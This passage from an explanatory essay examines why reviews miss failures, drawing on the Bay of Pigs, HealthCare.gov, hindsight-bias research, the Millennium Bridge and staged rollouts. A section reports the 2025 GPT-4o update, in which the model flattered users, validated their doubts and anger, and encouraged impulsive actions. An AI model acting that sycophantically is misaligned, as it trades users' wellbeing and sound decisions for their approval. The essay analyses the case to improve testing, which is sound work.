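Each inquiry had an obvious bias. Kirkpatrick's report assessed only the CIA, so it could hardly conclude that the White House was mainly at fault. Taylor's group included Burke and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, who were investigating their own organizations. Even so, most of the group's narrative supports Kirkpatrick's doubts about the air strikes. The group concluded that even with control of the air, the beachhead probably could not have lasted long without substantial help from Cubans or open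 US intervention. Burke and Dulles dissented in a footnote, arguing that early success might have set off defections and an uprising. Nobody can test their argument, which again depends on an uprising for which the CIA had little evidence.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis offered a different explanation in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of a close-knit group can value unanimity so much that they stop examining the alternatives realistically. His evidence included the conduct of Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide who opposed the invasion in private memos, said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for keeping quiet. Janis recommended that leaders keep their own preferences to themselves at first, assign someone to argue against the plan, and bring in outside experts.

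Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller, in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), argued that the groupthink theory owed its popularity more to intuitive appeal than to good evidence. Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs using records unavailable to Janis. He concluded that Kennedy's political worries and poor information explained the decision better than a desire for harmony. The Taylor inquiry's records support his point about politics. Officials feared that disbanding the brigade would look like giving up on Cuba, and Kennedy repeatedly sent the plan back to be made less conspicuous.

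Groupthink is an especially unconvincing explanation of the Chiefs' silence. The Chiefs and Kennedy's advisers were hardly a close-knit group, since most of the advisers had been in office for less than three months. Burke later said the Chiefs were reluctant to volunteer opinions because the new administration wanted to reduce the military's influence on foreign policy. If they kept quiet because they felt like outsiders, more team spirit might have helped them speak up. Janis's advice to assign a critic is still sensible, because a critic could have asked about the uprising whatever the reason for the Chiefs' silence.

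### Seventy clearances in Oakland

A public programme can fail even when nobody opposes it. In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration announced about $23 million of projects, including an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal, meant to create about 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed members of minorities. Three years later the agency had spent only about $3 million and created very few of the jobs.

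The participants broadly agreed on the goal. But the money, the building designs and the employers' hiring plans all needed decisions from several organizations with different priorities and deadlines. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points, many of which required more than one participant to agree, for a total of 70 clearances. If each clearance has probability *p* and they are independent, the chance of obtaining all 70 is *p*^70:

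| Chance of each clearance | Chance of all 70 | Number of clearances at which the chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 in 10 million | 4 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 99% | 49% | 69 |

An official who looks at one clearance with a 95% chance of agreement has no reason to worry. The problem appears only when someone counts the clearances for the whole programme, which a reviewer can do on paper. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that policymakers should think about implementation while designing a policy, and keep the number of steps small.

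The calculation proves too much, however, because governments do complete complicated programmes. Elinor Bowen addressed this in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982), in which she argued that the model leaves out how people actually obtain agreement. An official who gets a refusal can ask again. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success and officials can try three times, the chance of obtaining a given clearance is

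1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

and the chance of obtaining all 70 is 0.992^70, or about 57%. With four attempts it is 89%.

Officials can also negotiate several clearances as a package. If the 70 clearances are grouped into seven packages of ten, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 21%. Allowing a second attempt at each package raises this to 75%. One agreement can also make the next more likely, as when a mayor's support persuades the city's departments. In the extreme case, everyone follows the first decision, and the chance of obtaining all 70 clearances is 80%. Assuming independence can therefore overstate a programme's risk of failure, though it could understate the water tank's.

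Bowen's reply is convincing about the probability of eventual agreement, but retrying takes time. If officials need one month per attempt and handle the clearances one after another, 70 clearances at 80% each take an average of 87.5 months, or more than seven years. By then prices may have risen, supporters may have left office, and earlier agreements may need renegotiating. Delay was much of the problem in Oakland, so a reviewer should estimate both how likely the clearances are and how long they will take.

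### HealthCare.gov: warnings without a change of plan

On 1 October 2013 the US government opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people in most states could buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. About 250,000 people tried to use it at once, roughly five times as many as officials had expected, and much of the site stopped working. Only six people enrolled on the first day.

Reviewers had identified several of the problems. That spring, the consulting firm McKinsey told senior officials that the requirements were still changing, that contractors were designing, building and testing the system at the same time, and that the schedule left too little time to test it from end to end. It also pointed out that the site would launch at full volume and that no single person had authority over the whole project. These warnings were specific enough for officials to act on.

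*HealthCare.gov* (2016), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, examined the website's launch. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), had received 18 written warnings over two years. Its leaders took little action, stayed too optimistic and prepared few contingency plans. The inspector general considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical failure, and found that staff had grown used to bad news.

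CMS also weakened its own reviews. GAO reported in 2014 that the agency had moved an assessment of HealthCare.gov's readiness from March to September 2013, weeks before the launch. CMS then launched the site without verifying that it met its performance requirements. A review that late was unlikely to lead to a major redesign, especially since officials treated the October launch date as fixed.

CMS already had good advice, so more review would not necessarily have helped. It needed someone with the authority to cut features, delay the launch or limit the number of users, and a rule for when to do so. The failure led the government to put a small team with clear leadership in charge. The site was working for most users by December, and more than 5 million people had chosen plans through the federal system by the end of the first enrolment period.

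### Opponents, participants and second attempts

Unlike the wind that LeMessurier planned for at Citicorp Center, Castro responded to the CIA's plans. His agents had reported on the exiles' training camp in Guatemala four months before the invasion. The Chiefs had opposed the early air raid partly because it could alert him. According to the Cuba Study Group, his police made a coordinated uprising impossible after the landing. The plan depended on that uprising, and no earlier estimate based on Cuban opinion could fully account for Castro's ability to act against it.

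People can also decline to carry out their part of a plan. A group of 160 exiles was supposed to land in eastern Cuba to draw Castro's forces away, but it never went ashore. Two supply ships fled after the first air attacks, one of them to 218 miles south of Cuba. The crew of another ship was ready to mutiny if ordered back without protection, and some exhausted pilots refused to fly. The plan listed all of them as available. Engineers face a version of this problem with operators, as the Therac-25 showed, but equipment such as a pump cannot refuse to run because of danger.

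A plan like the Bay of Pigs invasion is rarely run twice. The brigade had one attempt, whereas CMS could repair its website and keep the same users. The CIA's main precedent was its overthrow of Guatemala's government in 1954, against a much weaker opponent. A single result is also weak evidence of a review's quality. Suppose one reviewer gives a plan a 30% chance of success and another gives it 50%. If the plan fails, the result favours the first reviewer by only 1.4 to 1 (0.7 to 0.5). Finding out which reviewer is the better judge would take many recorded forecasts on many different plans.

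## Were the missed failures foreseeable?

Investigators who ask whether reviewers could have foreseen a failure already know what failed. A programmer could have found the Therac-25's counter fault by asking what happens when the counter passes 255, but anyone who reads the code today knows which variable to check. This knowledge encourages hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. Psychologists measure the bias by giving the same evidence to people who know the outcome and people who don't.

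### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that started this research. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn how the event ended. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, so three of these groups read a false outcome. All the students then estimated the chances of each of the four outcomes.

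| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the outcome | Average estimate after reading that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher chance after reading that it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The outcome they read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who read that the British won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas won thought it much less relevant.

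A higher estimate after learning the outcome is not necessarily a mistake, because people can learn from an outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After drawing two of each and then another blue one, a person should raise their estimate of the share of blue balls. Fischhoff therefore told other students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. When students who knew the outcome guessed how others had answered without knowing it, the gap was 8.7 points. An investigator has much the same task when judging what a reviewer should have expected.

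People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their forecasts. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given. Inquiries should therefore trust a dated document more than a witness's memory of having worried about a danger, or of having considered and dismissed it.

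### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows what the risks were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but that killed 8% of patients. Although the students knew about the 8% risk, they gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

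*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found that the outcome had a large effect on how they judged a decision, even among those who said it should not count. An inquiry could therefore estimate the odds of failure correctly and still judge the reviewers too harshly. Reviewers who approve a reckless plan can also be judged too leniently if it happens to succeed.

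### A flood in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how people judge a precaution before and after an accident. They showed 76 Stanford students a half-hour presentation about an imaginary case in which the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could lodge under the lowered bridge and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth paying for if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

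Some students watched a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator, and 6 of 25 (24%) said yes. The others watched a trial after a flood and decided whether the city should have hired one, based only on what the city had known beforehand, and 29 of 51 (57%) said yes. For about half of the trial group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. This made almost no difference, as 14 of 25 students found against the city with the warning and 15 of 26 did without it.

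The evidence in both versions included a memo from the city's disaster commission that described the flood risk and recommended considering a winter operator. After a real flood, reporters would probably have treated that memo as proof of negligence. Yet three quarters of the students who saw it beforehand decided against the operator.

They may well have been right. A witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years, or 8.3%, and had never risen as high as the bridge. If a flood required both high water and a blockage, its yearly chance was below 8.3% and the operator cost more than the expected damage. But the new bridge could have made the past record unreliable, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred, which they call a foresight bias. The groups may also have differed because people are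 more inclined to assign blame at a trial than at a planning meeting.

### How large the bias is, and what reduces it

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results roughly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. At 0.39 standard deviations, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't. The bias was smaller for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. The Duluth result corresponds to about 0.8 standard deviations, but it comes from a small sample.

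Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists another by the same team, with 608 people and an effect of 0.40 on a related task. The first entry also lists two failures, but their descriptions are so similar that they may refer to the same experiment. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. The combined effect was 0.12. The bias exists in many settings, but its size varies too much for an inquiry to correct its verdict by a standard amount.

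Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it. Asking them to write down reasons things could have gone differently has reduced the bias in some experiments, and Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, recommend considering other explanations for what happened. But Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it.

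One recent experiment was more encouraging. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues asked people to estimate the risk that a released prisoner would reoffend. Psychology students gave higher estimates if they knew he had reoffended, but explicitly telling them to disregard this knowledge counteracted the bias. Forensic professionals showed no significant bias. However, each condition included only 13 to 22 people from each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and earlier studies disagree about whether expertise helps.

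### Two thousand warnings

Hindsight also affects which documents investigators notice. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the warnings before Pearl Harbor and wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Investigators rarely examine cases that turned out well. Baron and Hershey point out that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into successful policies. When a design works, people soon forget an engineer's written warning that it would fail.

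Suppose that an organisation runs 100 projects and that each receives 20 written warnings. Two projects fail, each because of something that one of its warnings described. An inquiry into the two failures will find a memo predicting what went wrong both times, and will probably conclude that managers ignored clear warnings. But the organisation received 2,000 warnings, and only two of them came true:

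2 / 2,000 = 0.1%

All 100 projects had the same number of warnings, so the existence of a warning did not help anyone tell the projects apart. A manager who picked up one of the two memos beforehand, knowing only that it was a warning, would have had no reason to give it more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

The warning may still have been worth investigating. Suppose each investigation costs $10,000 and always leads to a fix when the warning is right. Checking all 2,000 warnings would then cost $20 million, or $10 million for each failure prevented. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in a morning, so the checks would be worthwhile for failures of that size. They would make much less sense for projects whose failures cost $1 million each.

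The 0.1% may also be too low, since a warning can look wrong afterwards if somebody acted on it and prevented the failure. If 50 of the other 1,998 warnings led to repairs that prevented a failure, 52 were right, or 2.6%. Some of the rest may have described real dangers that the projects survived by luck.

Managers can do better by choosing which warnings to check. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 warnings cite a measurement, a test result or a calculation, including both that came true. Then 2% of these come true, twenty times the overall rate, and checking only these costs $500,000 for each failure prevented. The organisation has to choose its criteria beforehand, because an investigator who knows the outcome can always find something that made the correct warning stand out.

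### When somebody did know

Reviewers can also misuse hindsight bias as an excuse. After almost any failure, someone can say that it looks foreseeable only in hindsight. This defence is much weaker when the organisation had specific evidence of the problem and an easy way to check it.

The Patriot office in Alabama had data on the range gate's drift two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, and nobody needed hindsight to see that the data were worth following up. The written warnings about HealthCare.gov and the damaged O-rings from earlier shuttle flights were also specific enough to require an answer at the time.

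Specific warnings can still be wrong. Diane Hartley's calculations at Citicorp Center were detailed and documented, but the NIST researchers concluded that the winds she asked about were not the dangerous ones. Her question deserved a proper answer either way. A fair inquiry would check whether the reviewers examined the evidence and had reasonable grounds for rejecting the warning. They may have had such grounds even if the warning later proved correct.

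A bad outcome can also be legitimate evidence against a decision when investigators do not know what the decision-makers knew or did. Suppose that half of all review boards are careful and approve a fatal flaw 1% of the time, while the other half are careless and do so 5% of the time. After a fatal failure, the chance that the board was careless rises from 50% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 83%

A failure is a good reason to investigate the review that missed it. Once investigators have the board's minutes and can see how carefully it worked, the failure itself adds much less evidence about the quality of the review. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have no consistent approach to evidence from outcomes and sometimes overlook its value.

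### Reviewing the same plans without the outcome

Hiding the outcome would prevent the problem. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that the jury deciding on negligence does not learn about the harm. They doubt that a court could keep jurors from guessing that there had been an accident, since otherwise there would be no trial.

Mixing failures with successes avoids this problem. Roese and Vohs describe a physician who has seen a tumour on a recent X-ray and testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier one. To test that claim, a hospital could mix the earlier X-ray with those of patients who stayed healthy and ask other physicians to read them all.

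An organisation could do the same with plans. It might collect the documents that reviewers had for 10 failed projects and 40 similar successful ones, and remove the names and anything written later. New reviewers with the same expertise and time as the original ones would list their concerns and mark any serious enough to stop the project. They would know that some of the projects had failed, but not which or how many.

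Suppose the new reviewers would have stopped 6 of the 10 failed projects, each time because of the flaw that caused the failure. How strongly this counts against the original reviewers depends on how many of the 40 successful projects the new reviewers would also have stopped. If they would have stopped 24, they objected to 60% of both groups and could not tell good plans from bad ones. If they would have stopped only 4, or 10%, the case against the original reviewers is much stronger.

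When hardly any new reviewers flag a flaw, it was probably very hard to see on paper. The test works less well for a step that nobody reviewed, such as Knight's installation of its router software, because the file contains no plan for that step. New reviewers could at most notice that the plan was missing.

Famous disasters make poor test cases because many engineers would recognise them. A file assembled after an accident can also be unrepresentative, because inquiries collect the papers that bear on the accident. It may contain the crucial memo without the hundreds of others that surrounded it at the time. With only ten failures, a difference of one or two projects could be due to chance.

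No study of engineering or policy reviews appears to have run the full test. Kamin and Rachlinski's study comes close, since the students at the Duluth hearing judged the same evidence without knowing about the flood, but the case was imaginary and the study included no others. Gallop and Bischoff's torpedo experiment used a real project, but only one, so nobody knows how many equally alarming risks the teams would have found in an upgrade that went well.

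## What prototypes, simulation and staged rollout reveal

When reviewers cannot tell from a document whether a warning is right, they can ask for a test. Engineers can build a prototype, simulate the design, or put the finished thing into use gradually and watch what happens. A test can expose a failure that no reviewer thought of, but only if it includes the conditions that cause the failure.

### The Millennium Bridge

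London's Millennium Bridge, a 333-metre footbridge over the Thames with unusually flat suspension cables, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 2,000 people at a time walked on it that day, and it swayed sideways so much that many of them held on to the balustrades. The swaying died down whenever the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The bridge closed two days later.

The design met its code, but bridge codes did not yet cover this kind of movement. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, the bridge's engineering firm, reports that the vertical movement stayed within the limits they had predicted.

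Other bridges had swayed sideways before. A 1972 German report described a footbridge swaying under 300 to 400 people, and a 1975 film shows a large road bridge in Auckland swaying under a crowd of demonstrators. Few practising engineers knew of these cases, and nobody had measured how hard people push on a deck moving sideways. A very well-read reviewer could have warned of the danger, but could not have calculated how many people it would take to make the bridge sway.

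### A threshold at 166 walkers

Arup therefore tested the bridge with crowds, starting with 100 people in July 2000. In one test, people walked back and forth on the north span at the pace that matched its natural sideways rhythm, while the engineers added more walkers in stages. Newland reports in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* that the movement increased only slightly until 166 people were walking. The span, which has room for about 700 people, then suddenly swayed so violently that the engineers had to stop the test.

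The tests showed that the average sideways force from a walker is proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck. This force pushes the deck in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy to the sway, while the bridge's damping (friction and similar effects) removes energy. Both effects grow with the square of the velocity, so whether the sway grows depends on the number of walkers, not on how far the deck is already swaying.

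Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, published the formula for the critical number of walkers. One of them later restated it in Low and Burnton's *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*. For a span that sways in a smooth curve, it is

N = 8π*cfM* / *k*

- *N* is the number of walkers who add energy as fast as the damping removes it.
- *c* is the damping ratio, the span's damping as a share of the amount that would just prevent it from oscillating.
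- *f* is the natural frequency of the sideways sway, in cycles per second (Hz).
- *M* is the modal mass, the mass that effectively takes part in the sway, in kilograms.
- *k* is the force per walker for each metre per second of deck velocity, which Low and Burnton put at 300 newtons.

The other values for the north span come from Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*:

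N = 8π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 / 300 ≈ 73

This is less than half the 166 walkers in the test. Part of the reason may be that Low and Burnton propose a single value of *k* for all frequencies below about 1.3 Hz, when about 130 would fit the north span better. They also report that the swaying did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the limit, as if something such as wind had to set the deck moving first. A designer would have reached the same conclusion with either number of walkers, since both are far below 700.

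The formula also gives the damping needed for a given crowd. For 700 walkers on the north span, the damping ratio must be about 7%, nearly ten times what the span had. The centre span sways more slowly and needed more than 20%. Arup installed 37 dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and more than 50 weights on springs. In January 2002, 2,000 people crossed the bridge three times at different speeds, and the movement was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit. The bridge reopened the next month.

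A trial with 100 people on the north span before the opening would probably have gone well. Ingenia's article warns that a bridge's steadiness below the critical number of walkers is no guide to its behaviour above it. But Newland explains that net damping falls in proportion to the number of walkers, so if it reaches zero at 166, 100 walkers remove 60% of it. Engineers could have predicted the threshold without reaching it if they had measured the damping during such a trial, instead of only checking that the deck felt steady.

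### Do walkers have to fall into step?

According to Arup, people find it more comfortable to walk in time with a swaying deck, so their pushes add up. Strogatz and colleagues built a mathematical model on this idea. With their values for the north span, their formula gives a critical crowd of about 149, close to 166.

Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that walking in step is a result of the swaying, not its cause. When two people on a still deck put a foot down at the same moment, one the left and the other the right, their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck moves left during the step, it carries their feet with it. One person's leg becomes more upright and pushes less to the side, while the other's slants more and pushes harder. The pushes no longer cancel, and the net push is in the direction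 the deck is moving. Over many steps, a crowd can add energy this way even if nobody changes rhythm.

Belykh and colleagues tested this with three computer models, adding walkers one at a time, up to 275. In the simplest model the walkers could not adjust the timing of their steps, and the bridge still became unstable. In the other two the walkers fell partly into step, but only after the sway had begun to grow.

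Two bridges also provide some physical evidence. Instruments on the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol recorded two sideways motions at once under a festival crowd, and neither matched the average walking rhythm. Researchers estimated from video that at most 20% of the crowd was in step on a Japanese footbridge that swayed badly.

A model can predict the threshold fairly well even if it is based on the wrong cause. Arup's formula and the dampers work under either explanation because the engineers measured *k* directly. The cause matters more for the next bridge. If a deck sways at 0.4 Hz, people would have to slow their steps by a factor of about 2.5 to match it. A designer who believed that large swaying requires walkers to fall into step could leave out dampers to save money, which Belykh and colleagues consider dangerous.

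### What a simulation leaves out

Engineers can simulate hundreds of crowds, walking speeds and levels of damping without putting anyone at risk. Belykh and colleagues could vary the natural frequency of their simulated bridge, which is hard to do with a real one. Predictions also improve once engineers know which effect to include. Brownjohn, Fok and colleagues predicted that a 140-metre footbridge at Singapore's Changi airport would sway excessively under crowds, and then ran walking tests with up to 150 people.

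Before 2000, engineers generally assumed that the sideways pushes of separate walkers would mostly cancel. Suppose a simulation gives each walker a random sideways push that does not depend on how the deck is moving. The total push then grows with the square root of the number of walkers, so going from 100 people to 700 makes the sway only √7, or about 2.6, times as large. Running this model 10,000 times would give a very precise estimate of the sway for walkers who do not react to the deck's movement, but it would never show the sudden swaying at 166 people, because the model has no threshold.

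The simulated flights of Ariane 5 had a similar gap. They used the right trajectory but replaced the guidance unit, which contained the fault, with a software substitute.

Even a model that includes the right effect can get its direction wrong. In the simplest model that Belykh and colleagues used, walkers keep their balance by placing each foot according to how fast their body is moving sideways. Their steps damp the sway if they judge that speed relative to the moving deck, but amplify it if they judge the speed relative to the ground. Laboratory experiments give some support to the second assumption but have not settled the question.

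How researchers run a model also matters. An earlier study used one of the same three models with a fixed crowd on the bridge from the start of each run, and gave some support to the idea that walking in step caused the instability. When Belykh and colleagues added people one by one, as Arup had done on the real bridge, the instability began before people fell into step.

According to *Introducing the Millennium Bridge*, the project's engineers and independent checkers re-examined the design model after the closure. Meanwhile, others tested the bridge with walkers and with a mechanical shaker. The shaker was good for measuring the bridge's natural frequencies and damping, but it applies whatever force its operator sets, so only the tests with people could show how walkers respond to a moving deck.

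### How many trials it takes to see a rare failure

A staged rollout tests the real system with real users, so nobody has to model them. How likely it is to expose a failure depends on how many times people use the system before the next stage. If each use fails with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent uses all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

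1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, the formula gives:

| Uses so far | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

If a system fails on average once in 10,000 uses, a first rollout stage of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of showing no failures. Expanding straight from there to a million uses would produce about 100 failures.

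Someone also has to notice and report the failure. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses and users report only one in ten, there is one report per 100,000 uses on average, and it takes about 300,000 uses to have a 95% chance of receiving one. The uses have to be varied too, because a thousand sessions by ten colleagues with the same equipment and habits provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

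Staging can still limit the damage from a failure that it does not catch early. If the company stops at the first failure, which comes after 10,000 uses on average, it has one failure instead of 100 over a million uses. If only one failure in ten is reported, it has about ten before it stops. Both figures assume that people report the failure quickly and that the company can act on the report just as fast.

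### Approved ideas that made no difference

Companies that run websites have tested very many approved ideas on real users, mostly with A/B tests. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book on online experiments, describes these tests. The company randomly splits its users between the existing version and a new one, keeps each user on the same version, and compares measurements from the two groups.

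In 2013 the team behind Microsoft's search engine Bing reported that fewer than a third of the ideas tested this way moved the measure they were designed to improve. The share was even lower for Bing itself, which engineers had already optimised heavily. Staff had generally evaluated these ideas and thought them worth building.

This is a poor record for approval on paper, but it does not mean that two thirds of approved bridges would fail. Many of the unsuccessful ideas probably did no harm, and it is reasonable for managers to approve doubtful ideas that are easy to test. The figure also leaves out the ideas that managers rejected. If 30% of approved ideas work, the managers are choosing well when only 5% of the rejected ideas would have worked, but their review adds nothing when 30% of them would have.

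Managers reject some good ideas. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a 2012 proposal to change how Bing displayed ad headlines. It needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it a low priority and it went untested for months. When Bing tested it, revenue rose sharply.

### The GPT-4o update

An A/B test can give a good result on the metric it measures and still lead to a bad decision. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

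OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly" off, and several were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's guidelines for the model discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The company released the update because users had responded well.

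OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles an interaction failure, though OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

A larger A/B test would not have helped much, because people often like agreeable answers. If 55% of users prefer the new version in side-by-side comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and about 0.3 with 100,000. The larger test measures what users like more precisely, but they may like an answer that is bad for them.

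OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours. The failure became clear within days of the full release, after every earlier check had missed it.

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to the expert testers. That may be right, but its account does not include how often testers had felt something was off about updates that turned out well. OpenAI's other changes do not depend on the testers' record. It added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

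### Harms that a staged rollout misses

The detection formula assumes that *p* is the same at every stage and that failures appear immediately, but some harms take longer. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Suppose a company releases a product to 1% of its users, then 10%, 50% and 100%, at weekly intervals. If the product does harm only after 90 days of use, everyone will have been using it for at least 69 days when the first harm appears. Longer stages would help, but the company would have to know roughly how long to wait.

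Other failures depend on scale. On the Millennium Bridge, a thousand separate crossings by groups of 50 would almost certainly not have revealed the problem, because *p* was close to zero for groups of that size. Changing a system's inputs can have the same effect as changing its scale. Knight Capital's staged installation did not reveal the fault because the orders that triggered it had not yet started arriving. CrowdStrike's faulty file, by contrast, crashed machines so quickly that even a small first stage would probably have exposed it.

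Withdrawing a product also does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI could restore the old model, but it could not reverse decisions people had made on the new one's advice. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials has a 9.5% chance of appearing during 1,000 trials, and if the harm is irreversible, that is also the chance that testing will cause it. If even one such failure is unacceptable, engineers need trials in which it can do no lasting damage. Arup's trials on the north span met this condition because the sway died away when people stopped walking.

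More trials don't help if a system behaves differently during tests. If *p* is one in 100 in ordinary use but zero during tests, the chance of seeing a failure in testing is zero however large *n* is. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Repeating that test would not have revealed the excess pollution, which researchers had discovered by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

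## Research plans written by AI, judged on paper and then carried out

In 2025 a team at Stanford University reported a test of how well reviewers judge research proposals. People carried out 43 research ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. The AI ideas looked better than the experts' ideas on paper, but after people had carried them out, they looked no better and possibly worse.

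### Carrying out 43 ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reused the research ideas from an earlier study by the same researchers, in which experts and an AI system had proposed new ways of prompting language models, for example to make them less biased or better at maths. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far weaker than today's best. Reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

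For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from experts and 24 from the AI. The researchers named topics they preferred, and Si and colleagues assigned them ideas at random within those topics, so nobody could pick a promising one. Each person spent an average of about 100 hours running experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code.

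| Average score | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The first effectiveness score was a prediction, and the second was based on the results. The average score fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and by 0.05 for the experts' ideas, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the AI ideas ended up worse than the experts' ideas is less certain. The gap between their final scores is statistically significant if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but each project had several reviews. The gap is not significant when each idea counts once.

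Neither group did very well. On the reviewers' scale, 5 meant mixed results and 6 meant a noticeable improvement over existing methods in at least some tests.

### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

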